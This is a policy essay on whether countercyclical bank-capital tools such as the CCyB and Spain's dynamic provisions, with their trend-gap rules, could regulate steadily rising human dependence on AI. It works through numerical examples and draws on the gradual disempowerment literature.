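# Countercyclical macroprudential tools and one-way dependence on AI

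## Two kinds of financial risk, and the claim that dependence on AI only grows

Macroprudential policy is regulation that aims to keep the whole financial system stable, rather than single firms. Some emerging economies practised it earlier, but many countries built their frameworks only after the 2008 financial crisis. Its best-known tools are countercyclical, meaning that authorities tighten them during credit booms and loosen them in the busts they assume will follow.

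Some researchers think that human reliance on artificial intelligence may keep growing without a crash to reverse it. On their account, people and institutions hand more and more work to AI systems and lose the ability or the standing to take it back. If they are right, which regulatory designs suit a risk that rises without a cycle?

Hardly anyone has written about countercyclical regulation and dependence on AI together. The closest attempt is Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which applies six mechanisms of bank regulation, including countercyclical buffers, to the labs that build the most advanced AI. Mehta is concerned with the safety of the models that labs run internally, not with people's reliance on AI. He defines the "cycle" as the speed of capability progress, which can rise and fall "even if the long-run trajectory is monotonic", meaning that capability only goes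 up. The countercyclical part of his scheme would therefore relax in a slow year, however capable the models had already become.

### What a bank's capital does

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its own capital, which consists of money from shareholders and the profits it has kept. Capital is a source of funding, and the bank lends it out like the rest. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against thinking of capital as cash in a vault, as the common phrase "holding capital" suggests. Unlike borrowed money, capital does not have to be repaid, so losses on loans reduce it before they reach depositors.

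A hypothetical bank has £100 of loans, funded by £92 of deposits and £8 of capital. If borrowers default on £5, the bank has £95 of loans and £3 of capital, and it carries on. If they default on £10, it is insolvent, because it has only £90 of loans against £92 of deposits.

Banks can cover expected losses through the interest they charge. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default can cover the loss by charging a little over 5% interest. Banks hold capital for losses beyond the expected ones, which accumulate when a large shock makes many borrowers default together.

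Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with riskier assets counting for more. They also require capital buffers, which are extra loss-absorbing funding that a bank must have in normal times and can draw on in bad ones. Suppose the minimum for the bank above is 6% and the buffer is 2%, so its £8 is exactly enough. If it loses £2, it has £6 of capital against £98 of loans, a ratio of 6.1%. To get back to 8% without raising new capital, it would have to shrink its loans to £75.

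This is prudent for one bank, but if every bank does it in the same month, sound businesses lose their credit and asset prices fall as everyone sells, which causes new losses. An authority can break the spiral by cutting the buffer requirement to zero, which is called a release. The bank then needs 6%, has 6.1%, and does not have to cut its lending.

### Why regulators turned to the whole system

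That spiral is the main reason supervising banks one at a time was not enough. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors financial stability across the EU, wrote in its 2014 *Flagship Report on Macro-prudential Policy in the Banking Sector* that attempts by individual institutions to stay solvent can bring down the system they belong to. The ESRB also reported that there were 147 systemic banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2011, and that in the global financial crisis the median advanced economy lost output worth a cumulative 33% of GDP relative to its earlier trend.

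Before the crisis, authorities had already pointed out some vulnerabilities in published stability reports. Some authorities lacked the tools to address them, and many assumed that making people aware of a risk would be enough to reduce it, an approach that the ESRB concluded had failed.

Systemic risk is the danger of a disruption to financial services wide enough to hurt the real economy. *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), a joint paper by the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements, divides this risk in the usual way, into one dimension that develops over time and another that lies in the structure of the financial system.

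Cyclical risk builds up in a boom and materialises in a bust. Credit grows quickly, property prices rise, the higher prices make further lending look safe, and then prices fall. Authorities address this risk with the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB), which they raise as the risk builds and lower in a downturn, guided in part by how far credit is above its trend.

Structural risk comes from how the system is built. A bank so large or so entangled with others that its failure would bring them down poses this risk in a slump as well as in a boom. The matching tool is an extra buffer for systemically important banks, called the O-SII buffer in EU and UK rules. Its size depends on the bank's importance, regardless of whether credit is growing or shrinking. A description of the EU toolkit at EUmonitor pairs tools and risks in the same way.

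The line between the tools has started to blur. In July 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) announced that the O-SII buffer would also be releasable in a systemic stress, and set out a longer-term aim of a single releasable buffer. So it helps to distinguish what raises a requirement from whether anyone may lower it. The British O-SII buffer will still reflect a bank's importance, even though it can be released in an emergency.

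The purpose of the CCyB is to be released in a bust, which also ends the build-up that the buffer was meant to counter. If a risk only grows, its build-up never ends and regulators never have an occasion to release the buffer.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case that AI poses such a risk. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps of AI adoption, without machines suddenly seizing power.

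The argument starts from the question of why these large systems serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control them through votes, strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a less visible reason, that the systems need people in order to function. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security forces with humans, who can refuse an order. Ideas and customs spread through people, so a custom that ruins those who follow it tends to disappear with them.

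AI that can do most cognitive work would remove the need for people to do it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to companies that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. As income shifts from wages to AI profits, so does tax revenue, and a government that relies less on taxing wages has less reason to heed its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, as a partial existing example.

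"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that when a healthy state tries to correct an unhealthy economy, it often shifts the burden elsewhere. If the state redistributes the profits of AI, citizens come to depend on transfers, and the state gains power over them that it lacked when it depended on their taxes. Companies can meanwhile spend their new wealth on lobbying and on swaying public opinion. The paper warns that this could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

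They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or get richer through capital ownership or a basic income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise on legislation, draft it and even tell them what the law is. Human art may flourish at the margins of a culture that AI mostly produces. In absolute disempowerment, which is much worse, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, necessities become unaffordable, and states become indifferent or hostile to the people living in them.

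Relative disempowerment is the harder version for a regulator to deal with. Growth is strong, crime may be down, and public services may work better than before. A credit boom also looks like prosperity while it lasts, but defaults eventually reveal the problem. Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, need not produce any comparable event.

The case for this claim rests on incentives and historical parallels, and doesn't include a measurement of how fast people are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues list developing the necessary metrics as future work. They also think intervention is possible now, so their claim of irreversibility applies only to a late stage of the process.

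Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in the scenario reinforces the danger, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects conflict, organised resistance and uneven adoption between countries, with paths that may branch or reverse. The objection is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that people would not necessarily do so, because the pressures on each system spill over into the others, and a state or culture called on to protect people's economic role would come under pressure itself. But much depends on that answer, which is itself a forecast of how well states and cultures would withstand the pressure. Jedlička does not settle the matter either, since he offers his historical cases as illustrations of what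 can happen rather than as evidence of what will.

### Use, dependence and irreversibility

Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about institutions that stop needing people. "Dependence on AI" usually means nearly the reverse, that people can no longer manage without AI. The same replacement of human work can cause both, but one can happen without the other. For example, a company could dismiss its accountants while they were all still competent.

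AI dependence here means that people or institutions can no longer do a task acceptably without AI, or could regain the ability only with great effort or expense. People discussing it tend to conflate three claims: that AI use is rising, that dependence is rising, and that dependence cannot be reversed.

If a translation agency lets AI draft nine documents out of ten, its delegation, the share of its work it hands to AI, is 90%. That number alone does not establish dependence. If the system were switched off for a week and the staff translators could do the work, even slowly, the agency would not depend on AI. It would be dependent if those translators had lost the skill or left. A dependent agency might still be able to recover by hiring and training replacements within a year, but it might not if universities had closed their translation courses and the last experienced translators had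 retired.

Even a steep rise in adoption therefore supports only the claim about use. Records of what people do with AI also need careful reading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, does not count deferring to the AI as disempowerment in itself. It also distinguishes what happens in these conversations from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

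*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word "enfeeblement" for the gradual erosion of human abilities through overreliance on AI. It describes a loop in which weaker skills lead to more reliance, which weakens skills further. Such a loop can make dependence grow quickly, but it does not rule out people reversing their dependence through practice.

Irreversibility is the strongest of the claims and has the least evidence. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which human capability drops sharply once AI performance passes a critical threshold, and does not simply return when the AI is removed. The paper acknowledges that current evidence supports the rates of skill decay the model assumes, but not the threshold it predicts. Researchers could test the model by removing the AI and checking whether people recover along the same path by which they declined. The threshold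 remains a hypothesis until someone runs such studies over long periods.

A ratchet is a process in which each step forward is much easier than a step back. AI dependence is a ratchet only if it is much harder to reduce than to increase. That difficulty can range from months of retraining to rebuilding a lost profession. Legal rights are a poor guide to it, because an organisation may keep full authority to switch a system off and still have no workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore considers whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", and notes that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can keep it reversible.

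How easily dependence on AI can be reversed matters for the choice of regulation. If it is easy to reverse, an authority can watch, wait and correct its mistakes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) formally models the opposite case. In its model, if a systemic event cannot be undone, no amount of monitoring or intervention while the systems are running changes the probability that it eventually happens, and only structural measures taken beforehand do. The model concerns sudden cyberattacks on AI agents, so the result applies to a slow loss of skill only by analogy.

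The comparison with banking is limited because a bank's buffer absorbs losses of money, so one more euro of capital covers one more euro of loss. The harm considered here is lost ability and influence, and there is no equivalent way to calculate how large a buffer would cover a given loss. Ideas from finance can help determine when a requirement should rise, fall or stay the same, but they don't establish what the buffer should consist of.

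## How the countercyclical capital buffer is built up and released

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, sets the rules for raising and releasing the CCyB. According to its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the main aim is to let banks keep lending after a boom ends in losses. The extra capital also makes lending more expensive, which may slow the boom, but the Committee treats that as a side benefit.

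### The credit-to-GDP gap

The Committee tested possible warning signs against past banking crises, including GDP growth, property and share prices, bank profits and the interest premium that risky borrowers pay. The credit-to-GDP gap performed best. To calculate it, an authority adds up everything that households and non-financial companies owe, divides the total by GDP, and subtracts the long-run trend of that ratio. The total includes debt from all lenders, because banks can suffer from a credit boom that others financed.

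The ratio alone would be a poor signal, since it tends to rise over decades as financial systems develop. Subtracting the trend allows for this. The Committee estimates the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method for splitting a series of numbers into a smooth path and a remainder. If $y_t$ is the ratio in quarter $t$, the filter picks the trend values $\tau_t$ that make this sum as small as possible:

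$$\sum_t (y_t-\tau_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \left[(\tau_{t+1}-\tau_t)-(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})\right]^2$$

The left-hand sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the right-hand sum grows when the trend bends. The smoothing parameter, λ, sets the weight on bending. With λ at zero, the trend would match the data exactly and the gap would always be zero, while a very large λ would make the trend a straight line. Economists who study business cycles with quarterly data use 1,600. The Committee uses 400,000 because credit cycles last longer, and a more flexible trend would absorb much of the boom that the gap is supposed to reveal. Even with this value, the trend rises if the ratio keeps climbing for long enough.

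The filter is also one-sided, so the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter. An economist in 2010 could estimate the 2006 trend better by using later data that officials did not have in 2006.

The Committee then turns the gap into a suggested buffer, called the buffer guide. This is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, the total in which riskier assets count for more. At a gap of 2 percentage points or less the suggested buffer is zero, at 10 points or more it is 2.5%, and in between it rises in a straight line:

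$$\text{buffer} = 2.5\% \times \frac{\text{gap}-2}{8}$$

A gap of 6 points is halfway between the thresholds, so it gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra £1.25 billion of capital.

The Committee published quarterly figures for the UK, and applying the formula to them gives the last column below.

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Suggested buffer (%) |
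|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q1 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31 |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5 |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5 |

The Committee dates the start of the British crisis to the third quarter of 2007, three years after the gap crossed the lower threshold but only one year after the suggested buffer reached its maximum. If the authority had given banks a full year's notice of the final increase, the last part of the buffer would have taken effect in the quarter the crisis began.

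The thresholds fit this episode fairly well because the Committee chose them by looking back at past crises. It wanted the lower threshold to trigger at least two to three years before a crisis without requiring extra capital in normal times, and the upper threshold to bring the buffer to its maximum before major crises. In the year before the nine crises the Committee classed as very severe, the gap averaged about 17 points. Before six crises that came mainly from abroad, it averaged only 2.7. Germany's gap was about minus 11 in the year before its banks got into trouble in 2007. The gap therefore picks up domestic credit booms but can miss the danger when banks have lent into a boom in another country.

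### From the signal to a requirement

Authorities must calculate and publish the guide, but they may set a higher or lower buffer if they publicly explain why. The Committee expects them to compare the guide with other evidence, such as asset prices, surveys of lending conditions and borrowers' ability to pay their debts. If the ratio has jumped only because GDP fell, for example, raising the buffer could make a recession worse. This combination of a published benchmark and official judgement is called guided discretion.

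The Committee recommends reviewing the buffer at least once a quarter. When an authority raises it, banks get up to 12 months to comply, and they can do so by keeping more of their profits, issuing shares or lending less. A bank that falls short can stay open but faces automatic limits on dividends and other payouts.

A bank's buffer requirement depends on where its borrowers are, not where it has its headquarters. If a bank has 70% of its relevant lending in a country with a 2% buffer and 30% in a country with none, its buffer is 1.4%. This stops foreign banks from undercutting domestic ones during a boom. Other countries are obliged to apply the same rate only up to 2.5%, although an authority can require more from its own banks.

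The consolidated guidelines of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also include a sectoral version of the buffer, which lets authorities raise capital requirements for only one type of lending, such as home loans.

### Release

Reductions in the buffer take effect immediately. In a mild slowdown the authority can lower the buffer gradually, but under stress the Committee advises it to act promptly and to announce how long it expects the release to last. A bank that expects the requirement to return in six months has little reason to lend out the freed capital.

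Banks can use their buffers without waiting for a release, but they hesitate because falling below the requirement triggers the limits on payouts and may alarm investors. Behn, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *A positive neutral rate for the countercyclical capital buffer*, describe evidence from the pandemic that banks close to their buffer requirements increased lending by less than others. A release avoids this problem by lowering the requirement.

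It is much harder to find a statistic for when to release the buffer than for when to build it. In the UK table, the formula still gives the maximum buffer in early 2009, when GDP was shrinking and the crisis was well under way. In Japan, by contrast, the gap fell from about 12 points three years before the 1992 crisis to about 2.5 in the final year, so a mechanical rule would have removed nearly all of the buffer before it was needed.

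The other indicators the Committee examined also have faults. In several countries, GDP kept growing for more than a year after the 2007–08 crisis broke out. Property and share prices tend to turn too early, and bad loans often accumulate too slowly. The interest premium on corporate bonds rose sharply in 2008, but it had also risen after the dot-com boom, when no systemic banking crisis followed. The Committee therefore leaves the timing of a release mainly to judgement.

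### The releases of March 2020

The pandemic was the first broad international test of releasing the CCyB. In March 2020 the UK cut its rate from 1% to zero, Sweden from 2.5% to zero, Norway from 2.5% to 1%, and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%.

Authorities in the banking union, the group of EU countries whose banks come under the European Central Bank (ECB), had less to release. Only eight of the 21 countries had a CCyB above zero at the end of 2019. Behn and colleagues estimate that authorities there freed more than €140 billion of capital, about 1.5% of risk-weighted assets. Only €20 billion of it came from macroprudential buffers, including €6 billion from the CCyB. Most of the relief came from supervisors, who hurriedly relaxed requirements they had set for individual banks.

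Behn and colleagues cite work by Couaillier and co-authors, who found that the relief supported lending, especially at banks with little capital above their requirements, as one would expect if the requirements had been limiting their lending. But the CCyB made up only about 4% of the total relief, so the result is mostly evidence about capital relief in general.

Dursun-de Neef, Schandlbauer and Wittig (2023), in *Countercyclical capital buffers and credit supply*, found that European banks with more exposure to the CCyB before the pandemic reduced their lending in the first quarter of 2020. A plausible explanation is that these banks faced higher capital requirements when the shock arrived, and that the release came too late in the quarter to help much. Studies of the releases themselves have generally found a positive effect on lending.

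All of this evidence comes from an unusual crisis. Large-scale government loan guarantees and income support prevented widespread defaults, so nobody learned how well the released capital would have absorbed heavy losses.

The shock was also unrelated to a credit boom. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) notes that the Bank of England had released the buffer once before in response to such an event, the referendum on leaving the EU. A release can therefore help in a sudden shock of any origin, but only if there is a buffer to release, so many authorities now keep the CCyB above zero even in ordinary times.

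### Spain's dynamic provisions

Spain introduced a countercyclical tool in 2000, eight years before its banking crisis, and its experience provides the best evidence about a full boom and bust. The tool worked through provisions, the amounts a bank deducts from its profits to cover loan losses. Ordinary provisions are low in a boom, when few borrowers default, and jump in a recession. The Bank of Spain required an additional "dynamic" provision, based on the difference between a bank's current loan losses and the average over a full lending cycle.

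Suppose that losses average 0.5% of loans over the cycle. In a good year a bank loses only 0.1%, so it puts 0.4% into a fund. In a bad year it loses 1.2%, so it takes 0.7% from the fund. The charge against its profits is 0.5% of loans in both years. The real formula had more parts, including a minimum and a maximum for the fund, but it smoothed losses this way. Unlike the CCyB, it did not need an official to notice a boom or declare a bust, because the bank's own losses determined when the fund grew and shrank.

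In *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) measured the effect on lending using the Bank of Spain's register of nearly all business loans between 1999 and 2010, which covered more than 100,000 firms and 175 banks each year. Lending may fall because firms want fewer loans rather than because banks offer fewer, so they compared loans to the same firm, at the same time, from banks that the rule affected differently. If the more affected bank cut its lending to that firm by more, the firm's demand can't easily explain the difference.

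When the rule came in, banks had to set aside provisions averaging 0.26% of their assets. A bank facing a requirement 0.10 percentage points higher than another cut its committed lending to the same firm by about 4 percentage points more. But within three quarters the firms had replaced the lost credit, apparently by borrowing elsewhere, and the rule had no visible effect on their size, employment or survival. A loosening of the rule in 2005 had smaller effects in the opposite direction.

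In the crisis, firms could not switch banks so easily. Banks were almost 30% less likely to grant loans to new applicants than in good times, so a firm whose own bank had plenty of provisions was much better off. In the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* published under the same title, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) report that an extra percentage point of buffer increased credit to firms by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. The earlier version had similar figures for credit and survival but put the employment effect at only 2.7 points, so the employment estimate is less certain. An extra percentage point of buffer is large, almost four times the average requirement when the rule began.

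The Bank of Spain also did something close to a release in late 2008, when it lowered the minimum size of the fund from 33% to 10% of the losses it expected to be latent in a bank's loans. Credit to firms that borrowed from the banks closest to the old minimum then grew about 6 percentage points faster, according to Jiménez and colleagues. Some of this lending may have been unhealthy. Small and thinly capitalised firms benefited most, which the researchers consider consistent with weak banks taking a last gamble on risky borrowers.

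Spain's dynamic provisions reduced the damage at firms whose banks had built up larger funds, but they did not stop the boom or prevent the crisis. GDP fell by 3.7% in 2009, and unemployment later rose above 23%. The ECB (2022) similarly concluded that tightening capital-based policies in a boom is unlikely to restrain credit much, but that the accumulated capital and its release are very useful in a downturn.

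### Acting too late

Critics often say that authorities wait too long to raise the CCyB. In a boom, banks are profitable, borrowers are happy and the danger is only a forecast, so an official who tightens is blamed for harm that everyone can see. Lagaria (2021), in *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union*, describes a general "inaction bias" among EU countries before the pandemic. This bias left little capital to release, and only €6 billion was released in 2020.

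Authorities became more active after 2020, but their timing was odd for a countercyclical tool. Several in the banking union raised their buffers in 2022 and 2023, when credit and property prices were already falling (ECB 2025). They were trying to build up some capital that they could release later, while banks could still afford it. This seems to have been reasonable because the downturn was orderly, but the authorities were responding more to the empty buffers of 2020 than to the credit cycle.

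Guided discretion is the standard answer to late action. An authority that ignores a rising gap must do so publicly, when everyone can check the number, which makes inaction more embarrassing. The authority can still override the formula when it is wrong, as it would have been in Japan in 1991. An automatic rule would remove the temptation to wait, but it would have required no buffer from German banks before 2007.

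The answer is only partly convincing. Having to explain a decision puts little pressure on an authority if every neighbouring country is giving the same explanation. The formula can also set the benchmark too low. An authority that followed the guide perfectly would have stopped at 2.5% in 2007, but Bank of England analysis, reported in the Basel Committee's 2024 document, suggests that British banks would have needed a CCyB of 3.5–5% to absorb their losses without severely restricting credit.

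### Four conditions for a countercyclical tool

The Committee doesn't list the conditions under which such a tool makes sense, but its design and the experience since 2010 imply four:

1. **The risk returns toward a norm.** The trend stands in for a sustainable level of credit, and the buffer covers a departure from it that will eventually unwind. Otherwise the buffer would become a permanent requirement under another name.
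2. **There is a usable early signal.** Banks need about a year to raise capital, and officials need time to become convinced. The Committee therefore looked for a signal at least two to three years ahead. The credit gap has managed this before many domestic crises, but not before several imported ones.
3. **People can recognise the bust.** Someone has to decide that the bad times have come, or a formula has to respond to losses as they happen, as in Spain. It doesn't have to be a credit bust, as the pandemic showed, but it does have to be an event that officials can identify quickly.
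4. **Loosening helps in the bust.** A lower requirement lets a bank use capital that it already has. The evidence from Spain supports this condition better than the pandemic does, since Spanish banks suffered heavy losses.

Capital meets the fourth condition by its nature, which makes the condition easy to overlook, but other kinds of reserve may not meet it. Suppose a regulator required hospitals to employ enough doctors who could read scans without AI. If the AI systems failed for a month, the hospitals would need all of those doctors at work, so permission to employ fewer would not help patients.

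## What a countercyclical rule does when the risk rises steadily

A gap rule guides the CCyB, so the suggested requirement depends on how far credit is above its trend. Under a level rule, the requirement would depend on the amount of credit, whatever the trend. The two rules tend to give similar results in a credit boom, because credit is both high and above trend. They give different results when a quantity keeps rising without a boom or a bust, as AI dependence might.

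The examples below use invented numbers to show how a countercyclical rule behaves. They track delegation because a regulator could measure it more easily than dependence itself. The requirement could be to keep a certain number of employees who can still do the work without AI. The examples also borrow the CCyB's thresholds, which nobody has shown to suit AI. The rule requires nothing when the gap is 2 points or less and the maximum when it is 10 points or more.

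### A share that rises in a straight line

Suppose AI does 10% of the tasks in a profession, and the share rises by 4 points a year. The data lie on a straight line, which fits them exactly and has no bend, so the Hodrick-Prescott filter returns that line as the trend for any value of λ above zero. The gap between the share and its trend is therefore zero every year, and the rule still requires nothing in year 20, when AI does 90% of the tasks.

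The one-sided filter gives the same result, because the data up to any date also form a straight line.

A moving average does a little better. The average of this year's share and the four before it is always two years out of date, so the gap is always 8 points. More generally, if the share rises by $g$ points a year and the average covers $n$ annual figures, then

$$\text{gap} = g \times \frac{n-1}{2}$$

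This formula does not include the share itself. The rule tightens to three-quarters of its maximum in the first few years and then stays there, whether AI does 30% of the tasks or 90%.

By contrast, a level rule such as a 60% cap has no effect at first. If the level starts at 10% and rises by 4 percentage points a year, the cap binds after (60 − 10) / 4 = 12.5 years.

A real record of AI use would probably not be a straight line from the start, because AI did almost nothing for decades. So suppose the share had been flat at 10% for several decades before it began to rise by 4 points a year. Applying the one-sided filter with the Basel value of λ to quarterly data gives the approximate results below.

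| Years since the rise began | Share done by AI (%) | Gap from the Basel trend (points) | Requirement under the Basel trend (% of maximum) | Requirement under the five-year average (% of maximum) | Is the share above a 60% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 10.5 | 100 | 75 | No |
| 10 | 50 | 10.1 | 100 | 75 | No |
| 15 | 70 | 6.3 | 54 | 75 | Yes |
| 20 | 90 | 2.8 | 10 | 75 | Yes |
| 22 | 98 | 1.8 | 0 | 75 | Yes |

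When the risk rises steadily, a countercyclical rule is arguably worse than a rule that never acts. The requirement reaches its maximum when AI does less than a third of the work, starts to fall when AI does about half, and disappears when people do almost none of it. It falls even though the risk has not improved, because after enough years of steady growth the filter counts the growth as part of the trend.

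### When growth slows

In a second example, the share has been rising by 6 points a year and has reached 40%. Growth then slows to 2 points a year. The old trend pointed to 46% for the next year, but the actual share is 42%, so the gap is minus 4 points. A rule based on that trend would signal a release, even though AI does more of the work than ever.

The five-year average gives a milder version of the same error:

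| Year | Share (%) | Five-year average (%) | Gap (points) | Requirement (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of fast growth | 40 | 28 | 12 | 100 |
| 1 | 42 | 33.2 | 8.8 | 85 |
| 2 | 44 | 37.6 | 6.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 46 | 41.2 | 4.8 | 35 |
| 4 | 48 | 44 | 4 | 25 |

The requirement falls by three-quarters while the share rises by 8 points.

Such a slowdown must eventually happen, because AI's share of the work cannot exceed 100%. The false signal would therefore tend to come late, when most of the work has already moved to AI and the remaining human capacity matters most.

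The gradual easing that the Basel Committee allows in a mild slowdown is reasonable for credit, because borrowers repay old loans and debt falls relative to income when new lending slows enough. Slower growth in delegation doesn't reduce dependence on AI in the same way, because tasks people handed over in earlier years stay with AI unless someone takes them back.

Officials could override the signal, as they can with the CCyB. The Basel Committee warns in its current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), that the calculated trend "does not capture turning points well". But if the risk rises steadily, officials would have to override the rule every year rather than occasionally, and firms that wanted a lower requirement could cite the regulator's own published number.

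### Loosening in a recession

Authorities also release the CCyB in bad times, and firms would probably ask for the same treatment. Suppose a regulator requires a company to keep 20 employees who can do its core work without AI. In a recession the regulator halves the requirement, and the company dismisses 10 of them. The savings may even keep the company from failing.

When the economy recovers, the regulator restores the requirement to 20. A bank can rebuild its capital with profit from any source, but the company has to find or train people in a skill that fewer people now practise. If it adds only five between recessions, and the regulator lets it dismiss ten each time, its reserve falls from 20 to 10, rises to 15, falls to 5, rises to 10 and reaches zero in the third recession, although the regulator meant each release to be temporary.

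This argument is inferred from how the two kinds of reserve work and has no direct evidence behind it. It would fail if companies could easily rehire the people they had dismissed. One company acting alone probably could, since other companies would still be employing and training such people. But a countercyclical release applies to all companies at once, so many skilled people would lose their jobs in the same year, and some would change occupations permanently.

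Banks can normally use released capital as they like, but supervisors can block an imprudent payout to shareholders. The equivalent here would be to let companies move the trained staff to other work but not dismiss them. That would preserve more of the skill but save companies much less money, and saving money was the reason for the release.

### How regulators came to subtract the trend

The designers of the CCyB intended its gap rule not to respond to steady growth, so that it would allow for the long-run rise in credit that economists call financial deepening. A fixed limit on the credit-to-GDP ratio would eventually bind in many healthy economies. The Basel Committee chose the Hodrick-Prescott filter over a simple moving average partly because it gives more weight to recent data and so adjusts better to lasting changes in the financial system.

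In *Credit-to-GDP Trends and Gaps by Lender- and Credit-type*, written for the Federal Reserve, Bassett, Daigle and two colleagues (2015) argued that the credit-to-GDP trend had been a poor guide to how much credit was sustainable in the United States. They split American credit by lender and by type of loan, and calculated a trend for each part. These trends add up exactly to the overall trend, so they show where the supposedly sustainable growth came from.

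Nearly all of the growth came from two groups of lenders. One was the government-sponsored enterprises that finance mortgages, such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The other was mainly finance companies and other lenders outside the banking system. Nearly all of the growth was in home mortgages, which were central to the 2008 crisis. But mortgages had been growing for long enough that their growth had become part of the trend, so the gap no longer included it.

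With later data, the filter does show a large build-up in mortgages and in lending by these other non-banks before the crisis. Bassett and colleagues point out that this is because such credit collapsed in the crisis, which pulled down the estimate of the earlier trend. Even then, the filter treats much of the earlier growth as sustainable. If dependence on AI never falls, no later data will pull the estimated trend down, and the growth will look as sustainable in retrospect as it did at the time.

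The trend also makes the gap misleading after a boom. Baba, Dell'Erba and colleagues (2020), in *How Should Credit Gaps Be Measured?*, an IMF working paper, examined European countries, including Spain, Denmark, Greece and Portugal, where a long boom had pulled the trend up. Once credit fell, the gap became strongly negative and stayed that way for years. Read literally, it implied that credit should return to about its peak in the boom. By 2019 several European authorities were setting a positive CCyB despite a negative gap.

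One proposed fix is to make the trend more flexible, so that an old boom affects it for less time. Baba and colleagues report that Galán (2019), in *Measuring credit-to-GDP gaps*, found that cutting λ from 400,000 to 25,000 improved the early warnings for Spain. The same change would make the rule work worse when delegation rises steadily, because the trend would also catch up with the new rise sooner. In the example with the long flat record, the requirement would never reach half of its maximum, and it would return to zero after about nine years, when AI did 46% of the work.

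Baba and colleagues estimated the normal level of credit from a country's income, population structure, interest rates and similar factors, instead of from past credit levels. This method could in principle handle a steady rise, because the benchmark need not rise with credit. A regulator of AI would need a comparable theory of how much delegation is healthy. Some delegation surely is healthy, just as some credit growth is, and a level rule set without such a theory could block useful delegation along with the harmful kind.

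### The dispute over the filter

Other economists object to the filter itself. Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, showed that it can create cycles that are not in the data. Filtering a random walk, a series in which every change is unpredictable, produces deviations from trend that rise and fall in smooth, predictable patterns. He also found that estimates at the end of a series, the only ones a policymaker has, differ greatly from those in the middle.

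Hamilton's third objection is about λ. Anyone who accepts the statistical model that would justify the filter can estimate λ from the data instead of choosing it. For common economic series, he got values around 1 or lower, far below both the usual 1,600 and the Basel value.

Hamilton proposed a simpler method, which predicts the current value from four consecutive values some years earlier, using the average relationship in the past. The prediction error is treated as the cyclical part. For credit, the prediction is usually made five years ahead. This may well be a better statistical method, but it does not help with a steady rise, because past values on a straight line predict later ones perfectly and the error is zero. When growth slows, the prediction is too high and the error is negative, just as when the trend pointed to 46% and the share was 42%. In a reply to Hamilton with the same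 main title, *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, Moura (2022) adds that the new method also creates patterns of its own and that its trend lags behind the data by construction.

Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, accepted Hamilton's criticisms but still defended the credit gap. They argued that there is no accepted theory of how much credit is too much, so every gap is only an indicator, and the best one is whichever predicts crises best. They compared several measures on quarterly data from 42 economies between 1970 and 2017, a sample that included 34 crises. They scored each measure on how well it separated the quarters before a crisis from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

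A year before a crisis, the standard gap scored about 0.75. Hamilton's method scored 0.64 when the researchers applied it separately to each country's credit-to-GDP ratio and used only earlier data. It did much better with the full sample, which includes later data that policymakers don't have. *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises?* (2020) later qualified this result, finding that Hamilton's method slightly outperformed the standard gap when all countries shared the same coefficients. The improvement was enough for a policymaker to avoid about one wrong decision in ten years.

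The defence is persuasive for credit, but it rests entirely on a record of past crises, and no such record exists for a gap in AI delegation. If the harm arrives gradually, there may never be a set of dated crises to test the gap against, so a regulator could not choose an indicator this way.

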